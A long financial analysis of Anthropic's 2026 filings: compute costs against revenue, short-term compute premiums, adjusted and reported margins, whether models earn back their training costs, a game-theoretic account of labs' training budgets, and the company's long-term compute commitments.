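In July, before the accounts were public, Brookhart, Huang and Patel (2026) of SemiAnalysis, a chip and AI research firm, made the boldest forecast. Their *Anthropic 3Q26 Profit Over $1B* predicted a third-quarter profit of more than $1 billion, based on a model of the company's finances built up by product, price tier and customer type. They expected Anthropic to use its better margins to pay for new models that would extend its lead, and thought it could become the first company worth $6 trillion if it kept executing well. In September, Anthropic told investors to expect a second profitable quarter, according to The Irish Times' *Anthropic tells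 investors it will be profitable for second straight quarter* (2026).

Anthropic reported an operating loss for the quarter instead. Without the donation programme it would have made about $1.4 billion, so Brookhart and colleagues seem to have judged the underlying business well, though they were less useful for predicting its reported result.

### What the optimists have to assume

A model must bring in revenue for long enough to cover its training cost, and in Amodei's example each model does so for a full year. *Anthropic's S-1 in seven charts* (Azhar, 2026) reports that models no more than six months old bring in more than 80% of Anthropic's revenue, though Azhar still thinks the company can become reliably profitable. If the models in Amodei's example earned at the same rate for only six months, each would bring in exactly what it cost to train, leaving no profit.

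That calculation is too harsh if customers leave an old Claude model for a new one, because Anthropic still gets their money, although it is no longer credited to the old model. But this switching makes it hard to say what any single model earned. A customer who stays through three releases pays for all of them, and some of the research behind the first also went into the third. Treating each model as a separate business works best when each has its own costs and customers, which is rarely true of software.

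The return on each model also must not fall as models become more expensive. If each model costs ten times as much as the last, it must bring in ten times as much revenue. Anthropic's revenue has grown roughly tenfold a year. Parekh gives $41 million for 2023 and $386 million for 2024, and the figure for 2025 was $4.6 billion. To reach ten times that in 2026, Anthropic needs about $13 billion in the fourth quarter, which is less than its third-quarter revenue.

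Revenue can't keep growing tenfold a year for much longer. Two more years at that pace after 2026 would bring it to $4.6 trillion in 2028, roughly a seventh of the US economy. If budgets kept rising tenfold, the lab would therefore soon build a model that couldn't earn back twice its cost. The optimists' argument can hold without continued tenfold growth, as long as the lab slows its spending before it pays for that model.

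They must therefore assume that a lab is free to slow down. Amodei agrees with the sceptics that a lab can't stop training, but he thinks it can spend less than its whole margin on it. He compares AI to cloud computing, where three or four large companies compete without driving profits to zero. Entering the business takes enormous amounts of money and skill, and he expects AI models to differ from one another more than cloud services do. Economists call this a Cournot equilibrium, in which a small number of firms each decide how much to produce and prices stay above cost.

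The comparison is more reassuring about prices than about training costs. A few labs could keep prices well above the cost of serving customers and still spend the whole difference on training models to outdo one another. Diminishing returns would restrain that spending only if a slightly better model won slightly more business. If it won most of the market, each lab would have good reason to keep spending. AI that speeds up AI research would make slowing down even riskier, and Mowshowitz says Anthropic has built its business plan around such AI.

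Contracts also limit the choice. Tully counts $630 billion of infrastructure agreements in the October filing, and Anthropic can't cancel about 70% of that amount, so it would still owe that money if it trained less. It could use the spare computers to serve customers, which is how Amodei's lab makes its largest profits, but only if customers wanted more than they were already buying.

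## Whether compute costs have grown faster than revenue

Anthropic's revenue has grown much faster than its compute costs year over year. But the company still spent more on compute than it received from customers in 2025, and compute costs again grew faster than revenue between the second and third quarters of 2026. Sceptics and optimists both cite the growth in compute costs, and they often describe the same accounts in opposite ways.

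### From 2024 to 2025

Anthropic's revenue rose about twelvefold in 2025, from $386 million to nearly $4.6 billion, while its spending on compute tripled, from about $2.4 billion to $7.33 billion. Its compute spending per dollar of revenue fell from roughly $6.30 in 2024 to $1.60 in 2025.

A sceptic could use the same figures to look at the dollar gap between compute costs and revenue instead of their ratio. Revenue rose by $4.2 billion and compute costs by about $4.9 billion, so the gap widened from about $2.1 billion to $2.7 billion.

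The 2024 compute figure is the least reliable of the four because it comes from dividing the 2025 bill by a multiple that is probably rounded. If the true multiple was between 2.5 and 3.5, compute cost between $5.40 and $7.60 per dollar of revenue in 2024. Anywhere in that range, compute costs rose by more dollars than revenue did.

Both sides are right because each additional dollar of revenue came with about $1.16 of additional compute costs. That was far below the earlier average of $6.30, so compute costs per dollar of revenue fell. But it was still more than a dollar, so the shortfall between revenue and compute costs grew. To shrink the shortfall, a company has to add less than a dollar of compute costs for each new dollar of revenue.

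Anthropic's compute costs did not obviously grow faster than its revenue during 2025. In the first half of the year, it spent $2.334 billion on compute and took in $1.163 billion, or $2.01 of compute for each dollar of revenue, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). That figure fell to about $1.48 in the third quarter. Subtracting those nine months from the leaked annual totals gives about $1.44 for the fourth quarter, so the improvement had nearly stalled by the end of the year. Those last two quarters alone would have been good reason to doubt that Anthropic could turn a profit.

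### The first three quarters of 2026

The ratio then halved in a single quarter.

| Billions of dollars | January to March | April to June | July to September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 4.73 | 11.56 | 16.96 |
| Compute | 3.39 | 5.56 | 9.86 |
| All other operating costs | 3.01 | 5.02 | 7.66 |
| Operating result | −1.67 | +0.97 | −0.57 |
| Compute per dollar of revenue | $0.72 | $0.48 | $0.58 |

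Revenue and operating results for the second and third quarters come from the amended filing, as Rijo reports them. The first-quarter figures are the half-year totals minus the second-quarter figures. They agree with the first-quarter revenue of $4.73 billion in documents that Bloomberg saw in August, according to *Anthropic’s quarterly revenue passed $11.5bn, up more than 14-fold* (Stanciuc, 2026). *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) gives the third-quarter compute bill and its 77.4% increase over the second quarter. The first- and second-quarter bills are calculated from those figures and the half-year total of $8.945 billion. Some columns are off by 0.01 because of rounding.

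Anthropic's revenue passed its compute costs in the first quarter of 2026, but the company still lost money because it had $3 billion of other costs. In the second quarter it made its first operating profit, as Williams noted. Compute costs rose that quarter by only 32 cents for each additional dollar of revenue, at a time when Anthropic could not easily have bought more compute.

The pattern of 2025 reversed in the third quarter. Compute costs grew by 77% and revenue by 47%, so compute costs rose from 48 to 58 cents per dollar of revenue. Revenue still grew more in dollars, by $5.4 billion against $4.3 billion. After paying for compute, Anthropic had $7.1 billion left, up from $6.0 billion in the second quarter.

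Anthropic had more money left after compute than before, but its other costs rose by $2.6 billion, largely because of the donation programme. It is therefore a little misleading to say that compute pushed the company back into a loss. But a growing company should expect its other costs to grow, and it needs enough left from each dollar of revenue to cover them. Anthropic's operating result worsened by about 12 cents per dollar of revenue, and compute accounts for 10 of those cents.

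Sceptics have a better argument: each additional dollar of revenue came with 80 cents of additional compute costs. If that continued, total compute costs would climb towards 80 cents per dollar of revenue, and Anthropic would lose money even before counting share-based pay and donations, unless it cut its other costs sharply. That would take a while, since one more quarter with the same dollar increases in both would bring compute costs to 63 cents per dollar of revenue.

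The comparison with the same quarter of 2025 is more favorable. Over that year revenue grew 1,127% and compute costs grew 382%, according to 财经网's *Anthropic第三季度营收170亿美元* (2026). Annual comparisons are less sensitive to the timing of a single large contract, but they are slow to show a new problem at Anthropic, whose revenue a year earlier was only about 8% of its current level. The quarterly comparison is better for spotting a change of direction, though a single quarter doesn't establish one.

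The way Anthropic counts revenue makes all these ratios look somewhat better. When a customer buys Claude through a cloud company, Anthropic records the full payment as revenue and the cloud company's share as a cost, according to Goldman Sachs analysts cited by the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. If cloud companies kept a hypothetical 10% of Anthropic's total revenue, compute in the third quarter would come to 65 cents for each dollar Anthropic kept. This accounting method affects the ratio's level much more than its direction, unless the share of sales going through cloud companies has changed a lot.

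### The short-term contracts

Anthropic blamed the third-quarter loss mainly on the donation charges and $5.0 billion of compute bought under short-term commitments. The short-term compute made up about half of the quarter's compute bill.

Anthropic normally books capacity 12 to 18 months in advance, according to *Anthropic’s quarterly revenue jumps to $17B, losses grow ahead of IPO* (Deutscher, 2026). On that schedule, it would have ordered compute for the summer of 2026 during the first nine months of 2025, when its revenue totaled about $2.5 billion. Its revenue in a single quarter later reached nearly seven times that nine-month total. It needed more compute than it had planned for, so it bought more at short notice and paid a premium.

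Paying extra could easily have been the right decision. Without more compute, Anthropic would have had to turn customers away, limit their use of Claude, or take capacity from training, and customers who can't get enough Claude can go to OpenAI. But whether the purchase was worth the money depends on how Anthropic used the compute, and the $5.0 billion figure doesn't separate serving from training.

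The $5.0 billion paid for about half of Anthropic's normal compute bill. Deutscher calls it a charge, which makes it sound like a one-off penalty on top of that bill. If Anthropic had bought none of this compute, it would have saved $5.0 billion but lost whatever revenue the compute brought in. The avoidable cost is only the difference between the short-term price and what the same compute would have cost under a long-term contract.

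Anthropic hasn't published that difference. The filing says only that short-term compute "currently costs significantly more". Some arithmetic shows how large the premium would have to be:

- At a premium of 13%, the same compute would have cost $4.43 billion under long-term contracts. Anthropic would have broken even, so the premium would account for the whole operating loss.
- At a premium of about 50%, the long-term price would have been about $3.3 billion. Compute would then have stayed at 48 cents per dollar of revenue, assuming that none of the second quarter's compute carried a premium.

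The first is plausible for a purchase made in a hurry during a shortage. The second is possible, but the premium probably isn't the whole reason compute per dollar rose. According to the passage Cape Fear Advisors quote, the extra compute delivered that quarter "included" the short-term purchases, so there was other new capacity too, and some of it may not have been earning much yet. Lower prices also raised compute per dollar. Nolan reports that price cuts and discounts reduced revenue by about $600 million between the two quarters. Adding that back would lower compute per dollar by about two cents, if customers had bought just as much at the old prices.

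The $600 million is also slightly larger than the operating loss, as are the donation charges and, very likely, the premium. When a company is this close to breaking even, any one of several costs can account for the loss. Anthropic's choice of two is reasonable, but it could have chosen others.

### Whether the expensive compute will go away

Anthropic plans to replace its short-term compute with cheaper long-term compute as new capacity opens. It has been building up this capacity through what it calls Anthropic Direct, an arrangement in which it leases chips and runs them in data centres dedicated to its own use. It secures the buildings early and waits to commit to the chips until it knows better how many it needs.

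Cape Fear Advisors quote no date for this, and the plan doesn't rule out buying compute at short notice again. According to the filing, the company buys short-term compute in periods of high demand, and these will keep occurring if Anthropic keeps growing faster than it planned. The premium would then be a recurring cost of rapid growth, which is a better problem than having too few customers but would still reduce profits.

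The short-term bill may also rise before it falls. Anthropic doesn't name the supplier, but SpaceX, which sells computing capacity, is a good candidate. SpaceX reported that one unnamed customer paid it $5.028 billion in the third quarter, and Bloomberg reported in October that the customer was Anthropic. That amount closely matches Anthropic's short-term bill, though Cape Fear Advisors, which compared the two, notes that neither company's filing connects them.

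If SpaceX is the supplier, payments under the contracts are still far below their full level. Once SpaceX delivers all the capacity, Anthropic's two agreements with it will cost about $3.1 billion a month, or $9.3 billion a quarter, nearly as much as Anthropic spent on all its compute in the third quarter. The increase from $5.0 billion would be about $4.3 billion a quarter, roughly equal to the whole rise in compute spending between the second and third quarters, before counting any new capacity from Google, Amazon or Microsoft. To keep compute at 58 cents per dollar of revenue, quarterly revenue would have to rise by about $7.4 billion, more than it has ever grown in one quarter.

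Either company can end the agreements with 90 days' notice after initial periods that run to January and March 2027, so Anthropic could stop paying for one in April at the earliest and for the other around the end of May. Cape Fear Advisors assume that Anthropic would drop SpaceX before its other suppliers, partly because SpaceX's monthly cost is higher than the average for any other supplier Anthropic names. If it did, the middle of 2027 would be the earliest Anthropic could expect much relief from compute costs, though slower deliveries or a renegotiated price would change the calculation.

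Anthropic also needs the cheaper capacity to arrive on time. Some of its suppliers have to borrow money to build it, and Anthropic warns that the capacity may be late or cost more if they can't. It might then have to keep the expensive compute for longer, or do without compute that it could have sold to customers. SpaceX has the same right as Anthropic to end the agreements.

### How a 3% loss becomes a 15% profit

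Anthropic's adjusted operating margin for the third quarter was 15%, while its reported margin was −3%. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports Negative 3% GAAP Margin After Stock Compensation and Related Expenses* (2026) gives the two costs that separate them. (GAAP is the set of standard US accounting rules.)

| Third quarter of 2026 | Billions of dollars | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Reported operating result | −0.57 | −3% |
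| Donation programme, added back | +1.96 | +12% |
| Share-based pay, added back | +1.07 | +6% |
| Adjusted operating profit | 2.46 | 15% |

The adjusted margin includes the cost of the expensive compute. Anthropic could have tried to call the premium exceptional and exclude it too, which would have made the adjusted margin much less useful.

Some accounts give a margin of 11% for the same quarter. Mowshowitz, for example, cited that figure and revenue of $16.8 billion from Bloomberg a few days before Anthropic filed its third-quarter accounts. An 11% margin on that revenue would be a profit of about $1.85 billion, some $600 million less than the filing shows. The slightly higher revenue in the filing explains only a small part of the difference. Leaving out just one of the two costs doesn't give 11% either, since the margin is 8% without the donations and 3% without share-based pay. The earlier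 number may have been a preliminary estimate, but there is no public explanation. The filed figure of 15% is the one to use.

Excluding the same kinds of cost from both quarters makes the effect of compute easier to see. Adjusted operating profit rose slightly, from $2.235 billion to $2.463 billion, but the margin fell from 19% to 15%. Compute costs rose by 10 cents per dollar of revenue, while the other remaining costs fell from roughly 33 cents to 27. Anthropic was getting more revenue for each dollar it spent on staff and overheads, but the rise in compute costs more than offset that gain.

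Anthropic's September forecast of a second straight profit was for adjusted operating profit (Dina, 2026, *Anthropic expects a second straight quarter of adjusted operating profit*), so Anthropic met it despite reporting an operating loss. Bloomberg described the excluded costs as exceptional or one-time items. That description may fit the donation charges and settlement costs that, according to the Chinese business outlet Yicai, Anthropic excluded from its adjusted profit for the first nine months, but it doesn't fit share-based pay, which is also excluded and recurs every quarter.

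Share-based pay is likely to become a much larger cost. At the end of September, Anthropic had promised its staff shares worth $32.3 billion that it had not yet recorded as an expense. If it recorded that amount evenly over four years, a common period for such awards at technology companies, the cost would be about $2 billion a quarter, nearly twice the third-quarter figure. New awards would add to that cost. The gap between the adjusted and reported margins could therefore stay wide even if the donation charges stopped.

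Anthropic's margin was 8% in the third quarter, excluding donations but counting share-based pay as an expense. The second-quarter margin was at least 8% on the same basis, because the reported figure was 8% with any donation charges already deducted. Anthropic was therefore modestly profitable by this measure in both quarters, but its margin did not improve as revenue grew by almost half.

### The claim of more than two dollars

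Anthropic says its revenue is more than twice its compute costs, according to Kahn, who doesn't say what period this covers. The accounts support the claim only for the second quarter of 2026, when revenue was $2.08 per dollar of compute. It was $1.40 in the first quarter and $1.82 for the half-year.

Kahn's article gives $9.7 billion for what it describes as computing and infrastructure for research and development in the first half of the year. That can't all be compute, because Anthropic's total compute expense for the half-year was $8.945 billion. The figure probably includes researchers' pay and other research costs. Adding all of it to the article's $2.4 billion for serving customers would put compute at $12.1 billion, or only $1.35 of revenue per dollar of compute, which would make the numbers seem to contradict the claim much more strongly than they do.

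Kahn reported the claim as current on October 26, but it was already out of date. Revenue per dollar of compute had fallen to $1.72 in the third quarter. With its other costs at their third-quarter level, Anthropic needs about $1.82 to break even, or about $1.51 if the donation charges stop.

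## Whether income from today's models can pay for training the next ones

In the first half of 2026, Anthropic's sales came close to paying for the development of its next models. After covering its other costs, the company had about $9.0 billion left for research and development, which cost $9.7 billion. The total compute bill combines the compute that serves customers with the compute that trains new models, so it can't be used to make this comparison.

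### Serving and training costs

Kahn reports that serving customers cost $2.4 billion in those six months, against revenue of $16.28 billion. The $9.7 billion for research and development probably includes researchers' pay as well as compute. EconoTimes reported a total compute bill of $8.945 billion. Subtracting the cost of serving customers leaves $6.5 billion, most of which presumably went on training and experiments.

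| First half of 2026 | Cost ($bn) | Left over ($bn) | Share of revenue left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | | 16.3 | 100% |
| Serving customers | 2.4 | 13.9 | 85% |
| Other compute, mostly training and experiments | 6.5 | 7.3 | 45% |
| Rest of research and development, mostly pay | 3.2 | 4.2 | 26% |
| Everything else | 4.9 | −0.7 | −4% |

The three rows below serving are estimates by subtraction. They assume that serving costs were all compute and that all other compute went to research. On those assumptions, Anthropic's margin was 85% before training, 45% after subtracting training compute, and 26% after also subtracting researchers' pay.

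### Why estimates of the gross margin differ so widely

The Financial Times reported in September that Anthropic's gross margin was above 80%, while PitchBook had estimated about 44% for the second quarter. Both could be right, because they subtract different costs. Dina pointed out at the time that the newspaper's figure leaves out training and the share of sales that goes to partners such as Amazon. After the public filing, Palazzolo's *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics* gave a figure matching the table's 85%.

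For the PitchBook estimate, Rolfes subtracted the 56 cents he expected Anthropic to spend on all compute, including training, from each dollar of revenue. His "gross margin" is therefore comparable to the 45% in the table, and it greatly understates what Anthropic keeps after paying to run Claude for its customers. Compute actually came to 48 cents per dollar of revenue that quarter, so his method gives a margin of 52%. For the third quarter, it gives 42%.

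Rolfes had said such a reversal would make the second-quarter improvement "a timing artifact", because a discount on SpaceX's compute ended in July. Rolfes may be right, but this measure worsens whenever a lab buys more compute for training, even if its customers cost no more to serve. Sacra's company profile of Anthropic (2026) also warns that the ratio of revenue to compute doesn't establish a gross margin.

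The margin has also risen so fast that estimates a few months apart can differ a lot. Kahn reports that the cost of serving rose 135% in a year, which implies that it was about $1.0 billion in the first half of 2025. Revenue in that period was $1.16 billion, so the margin was about 12%. For 2025 as a whole, the research group Epoch AI uses 40%, a figure reported by The Information. SemiAnalysis put the margin on serving at 38% when Anthropic's run rate was $9 billion and at more than 70% when it reached $44 billion, according to an investment memo by Galileo Research (2026).

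Some outsiders estimate the cost of serving a model from the speed and hourly price of the chips. A comment on the LessWrong post *AI companies are already profitable in the way that matters* does this for a model that uses a trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, on each token it reads. Each parameter takes two arithmetic operations, so a million tokens take two billion billion. A recent Nvidia chip running at 60% of its top speed does that in about five and a half minutes, which costs 40 cents at $4.30 an hour. With a less efficient number format, the cost would be about $1 by the comment's figures. Anthropic charged $5 per million input tokens for Claude Opus 4.7, so at that price a model of that size would have had a margin of 80% or more on input.

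But the size of Opus isn't public, and output tokens cost more to produce than input tokens. FutureSearch's *Is OpenAI Profitable?* (2024) estimated a 75% margin on OpenAI's sales to developers. When FutureSearch graded its own work two years later, it admitted that nobody could check the estimate.

Anthropic's filing gives a firmer figure, an 85% margin, but it may leave out the cost of serving people who use Claude for free, which would make it too high. At OpenAI, free users took up 40% to 50% of serving compute in 2025, according to *Can AI companies become profitable?* (Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho, 2026). Anthropic sells mostly to businesses, so its share is probably lower. If free users cost Anthropic as much as paying ones, and it recorded that cost elsewhere, the true margin would be about 70%. If cloud partners also kept a hypothetical 10% of revenue, it would be about 60%.

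Any serving costs that Anthropic doesn't count as such must appear elsewhere in its accounts, which limits how far the margin can fall. Everything outside serving and research, including lawyers and offices, came to $4.9 billion. Counting all of it as serving costs would still leave a margin of 55%. The margin before training is therefore between 55% and 85%, unless Anthropic records some of its serving costs as research.

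### Whether GPT-5 earned back its cost

A model can earn a high margin on serving and still not repay its development cost if rivals overtake it too soon. Sevilla and colleagues, writing for Epoch AI, tested this on OpenAI's GPT-5, using press reports and public estimates. OpenAI doesn't publish revenue by model, so they counted all of the company's sales from GPT-5's release on August 7, 2025 to GPT-5.2's release on December 11.

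OpenAI's monthly revenue first passed $1 billion in July and reached about $1.7 billion by the end of the year. At an average of $1.5 billion a month, revenue over four months comes to $6 billion. Sevilla and colleagues estimated the cost of serving users in that period by taking a reported gross margin of 33% for the whole year and assigning costs in proportion to revenue. They arrived at about $4 billion, including free users, which left a gross profit of $2 billion. Staff, marketing and office costs used up nearly all of it, even before counting the roughly 20% of revenue that OpenAI owed Microsoft.

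The development cost was harder to estimate. OpenAI spent about $15 billion on research and development in 2025, and there is no obvious way to decide how much of that to attribute to GPT-5. The analysis counted only the spending between April, when OpenAI released its o3 model, and the launch of GPT-5 in August. That came to about $5 billion, so GPT-5 earned back about 40% of its development cost in its four months as the leading model.

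Under other assumptions about the margin, GPT-5's gross profit still falls short of the $5 billion spent on research. At 45%, the top of Epoch's range, it would have been $2.7 billion. Treating free users as a marketing expense raises it to between $3.6 billion and $4 billion. The result depends much more on how much of the research OpenAI can reuse. If at least 60% of the $5 billion benefited later models, GPT-5's gross profit covered the rest.

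Whether a model recovers its development costs also depends on how long it earns money. At $500 million of gross profit a month, GPT-5 needed ten months to repay $5 billion. When Sevilla and colleagues included GPT-5.2 in the calculation, gross profit rose to about $4 billion by early March 2026, but development costs rose to more than $7 billion. They thought the two models together might break even after another three months.

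The cost of any one model depends partly on how failed experiments are counted. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic publishes how much of its research compute goes to ideas that never reach a product. Oil companies have a similar problem with dry wells. US accounting rules let them either record a dry well as an immediate loss or spread its cost over the oil from successful wells, but the company has to pay for it either way. Counting only a model's final training run would make the model look profitable while leaving out the cost of the experiments that led to it.

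### The same test for Anthropic

Anthropic's accounts now allow a rough version of Epoch's test, which the company passes. It spent about $9.4 billion in total in the second half of 2025, judging by the leaked annual totals and the half-year figures in the public filing. If Epoch AI's 2025 figures are right, about $1.7 billion of that went on serving customers, so research and development cost at most $7.7 billion. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic made a gross profit of $13.9 billion, almost twice that amount. Even after $4.9 billion of other costs, it had $9.0 billion left, enough to repay the earlier research.

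Anthropic's income from its models rose more because of revenue growth than because of its higher margin. Revenue in the first half of 2026 was nearly five times the $3.4 billion of the previous half-year. Without that growth, even an 85% margin would have left only $2.9 billion.

This test can prove only so much, because it compares a fast-growing lab's current income with its smaller research budget from an earlier period. Once growth slows, the past and current research budgets become similar, and the lab has to pay for research out of income from the same period. By that stricter standard, Anthropic fell $0.7 billion short in the first half of 2026.

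Anthropic's models, like GPT-5, have little time to earn revenue. In *Post-Noise Notes on the Anthropic S-1*, Kedrosky (2026) interprets the high share of revenue from models less than six months old as a "rapid race against churn", in which the company must keep renewing its product while trying to earn back its costs. Some of that churn, though, is only customers moving from one Claude model to the next.

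Falling prices are better evidence that an old model soon loses its earning power. Epoch AI's *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026) estimates that prices fall thirteenfold a year. If the price of a given level of ability falls steadily at that rate, work that costs $10 in January costs about $2.80 by July. A lab that skipped a generation could keep its old price only if customers would pay extra to avoid switching.

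### Whether training budgets can level off

A lab can keep raising its training budget and still make a profit if its income grows faster, as income recently has at Anthropic and OpenAI. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent about $4.1 billion on compute for training and research in 2025. The $6.5 billion for the first half of 2026 is roughly three times that rate, while Anthropic's revenue ran at seven times its 2025 rate. OpenAI's research compute rose about 2.3-fold in 2025, while its revenue more than tripled.

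Revenue growth will slow eventually, and labs will then have to restrain their training budgets. But whichever lab does so first may lose customers to the others.

Suppose two labs each earn $10 billion a year after serving costs and spend $4 billion of it on training. Either can double its training budget to $8 billion. If only one does, its better model takes $5 billion of business from the other. The table shows the first lab's profit in billions of dollars:

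| | Rival spends $4bn | Rival spends $8bn |
|---|---|---|
| Lab spends $4bn | 6 | 1 |
| Lab spends $8bn | 7 | 2 |

The lab and its rival face a prisoner's dilemma. Each earns $1 billion more by doubling its budget, whatever the other does, so both double and each earns $2 billion, although both would have earned $6 billion if neither had doubled.

The labs avoid this trap if customers are slower to switch. If the better model won only $3 billion of business, doubling the training budget would cost more than it brought in, and neither lab would do it. Whether the labs keep raising their budgets therefore depends on whether an extra dollar spent on training brings in more than a dollar of business.

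The evidence is mixed on whether customers leave a lab when its models fall behind. Sacra describes companies that use both Anthropic and OpenAI and shift work between them as new releases change which model is best. Rolfes thinks that a benchmark lead loses half its value in six to twelve months, but that customers who have built Claude Code into their systems are less likely to leave. In the third quarter, Anthropic's growth slowed sharply, but its revenue still rose by almost half. If its models had fallen behind, as Mowshowitz believes, that result supports a view between these two. One quarter is too short to show what happens to a lab that stays behind.

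Dario Amodei expects diminishing returns to limit training to about half of a lab's compute. Anthropic has been moving away from that split. Training and research took about 60% of its compute in 2025, according to Epoch AI, and serving paying customers took only about 27% in the first half of 2026. The industry may stabilize later, but spending so far shows little sign of it.

#### What might slow the spending

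If no lab could get more chips or electricity, none could outspend the others, and labs might profit from the models they already had. But shortages also limit sales, because labs can use much of the same hardware to train models and to serve customers. In Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*, Rolfes distinguishes capacity under contract from capacity that is "powered, permitted and online", and expects delays to hurt both Anthropic's growth and its margins. A shortage would limit the race without ending it, because labs could still move compute from customers to training.

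Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* argues from Anthropic's expansion that financing is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to growth in compute. It also reported in June that capital spending at five big technology companies was on track to overtake their operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026. Those companies supply much of the compute, so their need to borrow could limit growth later.

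Cheaper training wouldn't necessarily make the labs more profitable. Suppose better methods halved the cost of training in the example, to $2 billion for the ordinary model and $4 billion for the better one. If both labs trained the better model, each would earn $6 billion instead of $2 billion. But outspending a rival would now cost only $2 billion extra, so it would be profitable even if it brought in much less business. The labs would keep the savings only if they didn't spend them on a still better model.

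The labs once expected their training costs to peak. Projections obtained by the Wall Street Journal and summarised by Galileo Research put Anthropic's peak at about $30 billion a year and OpenAI's at $121 billion in 2028. At its third-quarter revenue, Anthropic could roughly afford its peak, since it would have about $37 billion a year if 55% of revenue were again left after all costs except research.

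However, the projection is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's later contracts. Its commitments through 2030 average about $105 billion a year, mostly for compute. If training took only $30 billion of that, customers would have to use about 70% of the compute, compared with roughly a quarter in early 2026. Either Anthropic expects customer use to grow enormously, or it no longer expects training to peak at $30 billion. Growth in customer use would be much better for its profits.

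Fewer rivals would help prices more than training budgets, since two labs are enough to produce a race in the example. Labs might escape the race by specialising. Sevilla and colleagues suggest that labs could earn for longer in separate niches, such as Anthropic's in coding, but Parekh notes that OpenAI, Google and others quickly followed Anthropic into that niche.

Labs could also agree to slow down together. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic won't carry out most of the "Pacing the Frontier" measures on its own because it thinks they need to apply across the industry. In the example, a lab that held back alone would earn the least, which is a financial reason for the same position.

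#### AI that speeds up AI research

Anthropic plans to keep up with its rivals by using AI to build better AI, which makes a levelling-off less likely in the near term. If Claude can design and run useful experiments, Anthropic gets more progress from each dollar of research compute, and so has a reason to buy more. Sevilla and colleagues describe an extreme case in which a lab with a small lead uses its better models to speed up its own research until it has a huge lead. In that case, the better model in the example would win far more than $5 billion of business.

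The same technology could eventually reduce costs. AI might find good ideas with fewer failed experiments, or do work that labs now pay researchers very highly to do. Anthropic might then need less than the $3.2 billion it spent on research besides compute. But if rivals had similar tools, every lab would be tempted to spend the savings on more research.

### Investment or running cost

The optimists treat training as an investment and would count its cost when the model brings in income. If Anthropic had charged its research costs from the second half of 2025 against its income in the first half of 2026, it would have reported an operating profit of at least $1.3 billion instead of a loss of $0.7 billion.

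The sceptics treat training as a running cost, like a shop's spending on new stock. This fits a lab that must replace its models every few months just to keep its customers. When models last such a short time, the choice of accounting method matters only while budgets are growing. If Anthropic spent $9.7 billion on research every half-year, both methods would soon record that same amount as each half-year's expense.

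Treating training as a running cost is the better way to judge whether a lab can support itself, at least while a lab that stopped training new models would lose customers. This is too strict for research that stays useful across several generations, such as a better training method, because a lab could reasonably spread its cost over years. It is also too strict for spending that opens up new markets, since a lab could cut that and keep its existing customers. The final training run of a model that will be out of date in six months is much harder to justify as an investment. Anthropic's $9.7 billion includes all three kinds of spending, and the published figures don't separate them.

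## Whether fixed compute bills can be met by customers who are free to leave

Anthropic's compute contracts last for years, but most of its customers can leave at short notice. Its sales need to grow by about 36% a year until the end of 2030 to pay for those contracts out of revenue. If sales held steady, the cash it has already raised would cover the shortfall until about then, but investors, rather than customers, would be paying much of the bill.

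### What Anthropic has agreed to pay

The leaked draft listed at least $518 billion of spending with six partners over about a decade. Dina gave figures for five of those partners, which account for 96% of the total. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) and *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) report later figures for four of the five.

| Billions of dollars | Leaked draft | Public filings |
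|---|---|---|
| Google | 111.1 | at least 121.3 |
| Amazon | 110.0 | at least 110.0 |
| Microsoft | 31.4 | at least 44.9 |
| Equipment leases tied to Broadcom | about 161.2 | – |
| SpaceXAI, a SpaceX subsidiary that early reports called xAI | up to 84.5 | up to 120.5 |

According to the draft, about 80% of the $518 billion was either non-cancellable or due no matter how little compute Anthropic used. The first four rows of the draft column add up to $413.7 billion, almost exactly 80%, so those four are probably the fixed commitments and the rest avoidable.

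The contracts with Google and Amazon have minimum-spend clauses. With invented figures, such a clause works like this:

1. A lab promises to buy at least $10 billion of compute from a cloud company over a set period.
2. The lab uses only $7 billion of compute, and the cloud company bills it for that amount.
3. At the end of the period, the cloud company compares the bills with the minimum.
4. The lab pays the missing $3 billion, known as a true-up, and gets no compute for it.

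In the example, the true-up makes each unit of compute the lab uses 43% more expensive than the agreed price. The lab pays for its actual use or the minimum, whichever is larger, so if it had used $12 billion of compute, it would have paid $12 billion.

The clause also gives a lab a reason to cut prices when demand falls. Until the lab reaches the minimum, using more compute costs it nothing extra, so it gains by selling that compute at almost any price. If several labs had contracts like this, a fall in demand could quickly lead to a price war.

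Anthropic can end its contract with Google, Amazon or Microsoft only if the supplier seriously breaches it and doesn't fix the breach. It can also drop any part of the Microsoft contract for which Microsoft hasn't delivered the capacity. Sean points out that the cloud companies are paid only as they deliver capacity. A late data centre therefore postpones some of the bill, along with any revenue Anthropic hoped to earn from that data centre.

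SpaceXAI's contracts are much easier to leave. If Anthropic gave notice as soon as it could, it would pay roughly $30 billion of the $120.5 billion.

Under the Broadcom leases, Anthropic rents chips for five years and owes the full rent even if it doesn't use them. *Anthropic's S-1* (Smalera, 2026) describes a similar arrangement that the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone were putting together in June. They were raising about $36 billion for a separate company that would buy TPUs, Google's AI chips, and lease them to Anthropic. Broadcom would protect some of the lenders if the chips lost more value than expected.

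Anthropic can put off some of its rent. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Broadcom has agreed to accept up to $42 billion in notes instead of cash. The notes normally carry 9% interest, which Broadcom adds to the debt every quarter. At that rate, $1 billion of unpaid rent would grow to $1.56 billion in five years. Deferring rent would help Anthropic through a bad year, but it is an expensive way to pay for chips that may be obsolete by the time the debt is due.

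Some power and data-centre contracts last 20 years, four times as long as the chip leases (Global Data Center Hub, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion*). Anthropic can't escape these bills by using less, and because the contracts pass on fuel costs without a cap, the bills could rise if gas became more expensive.

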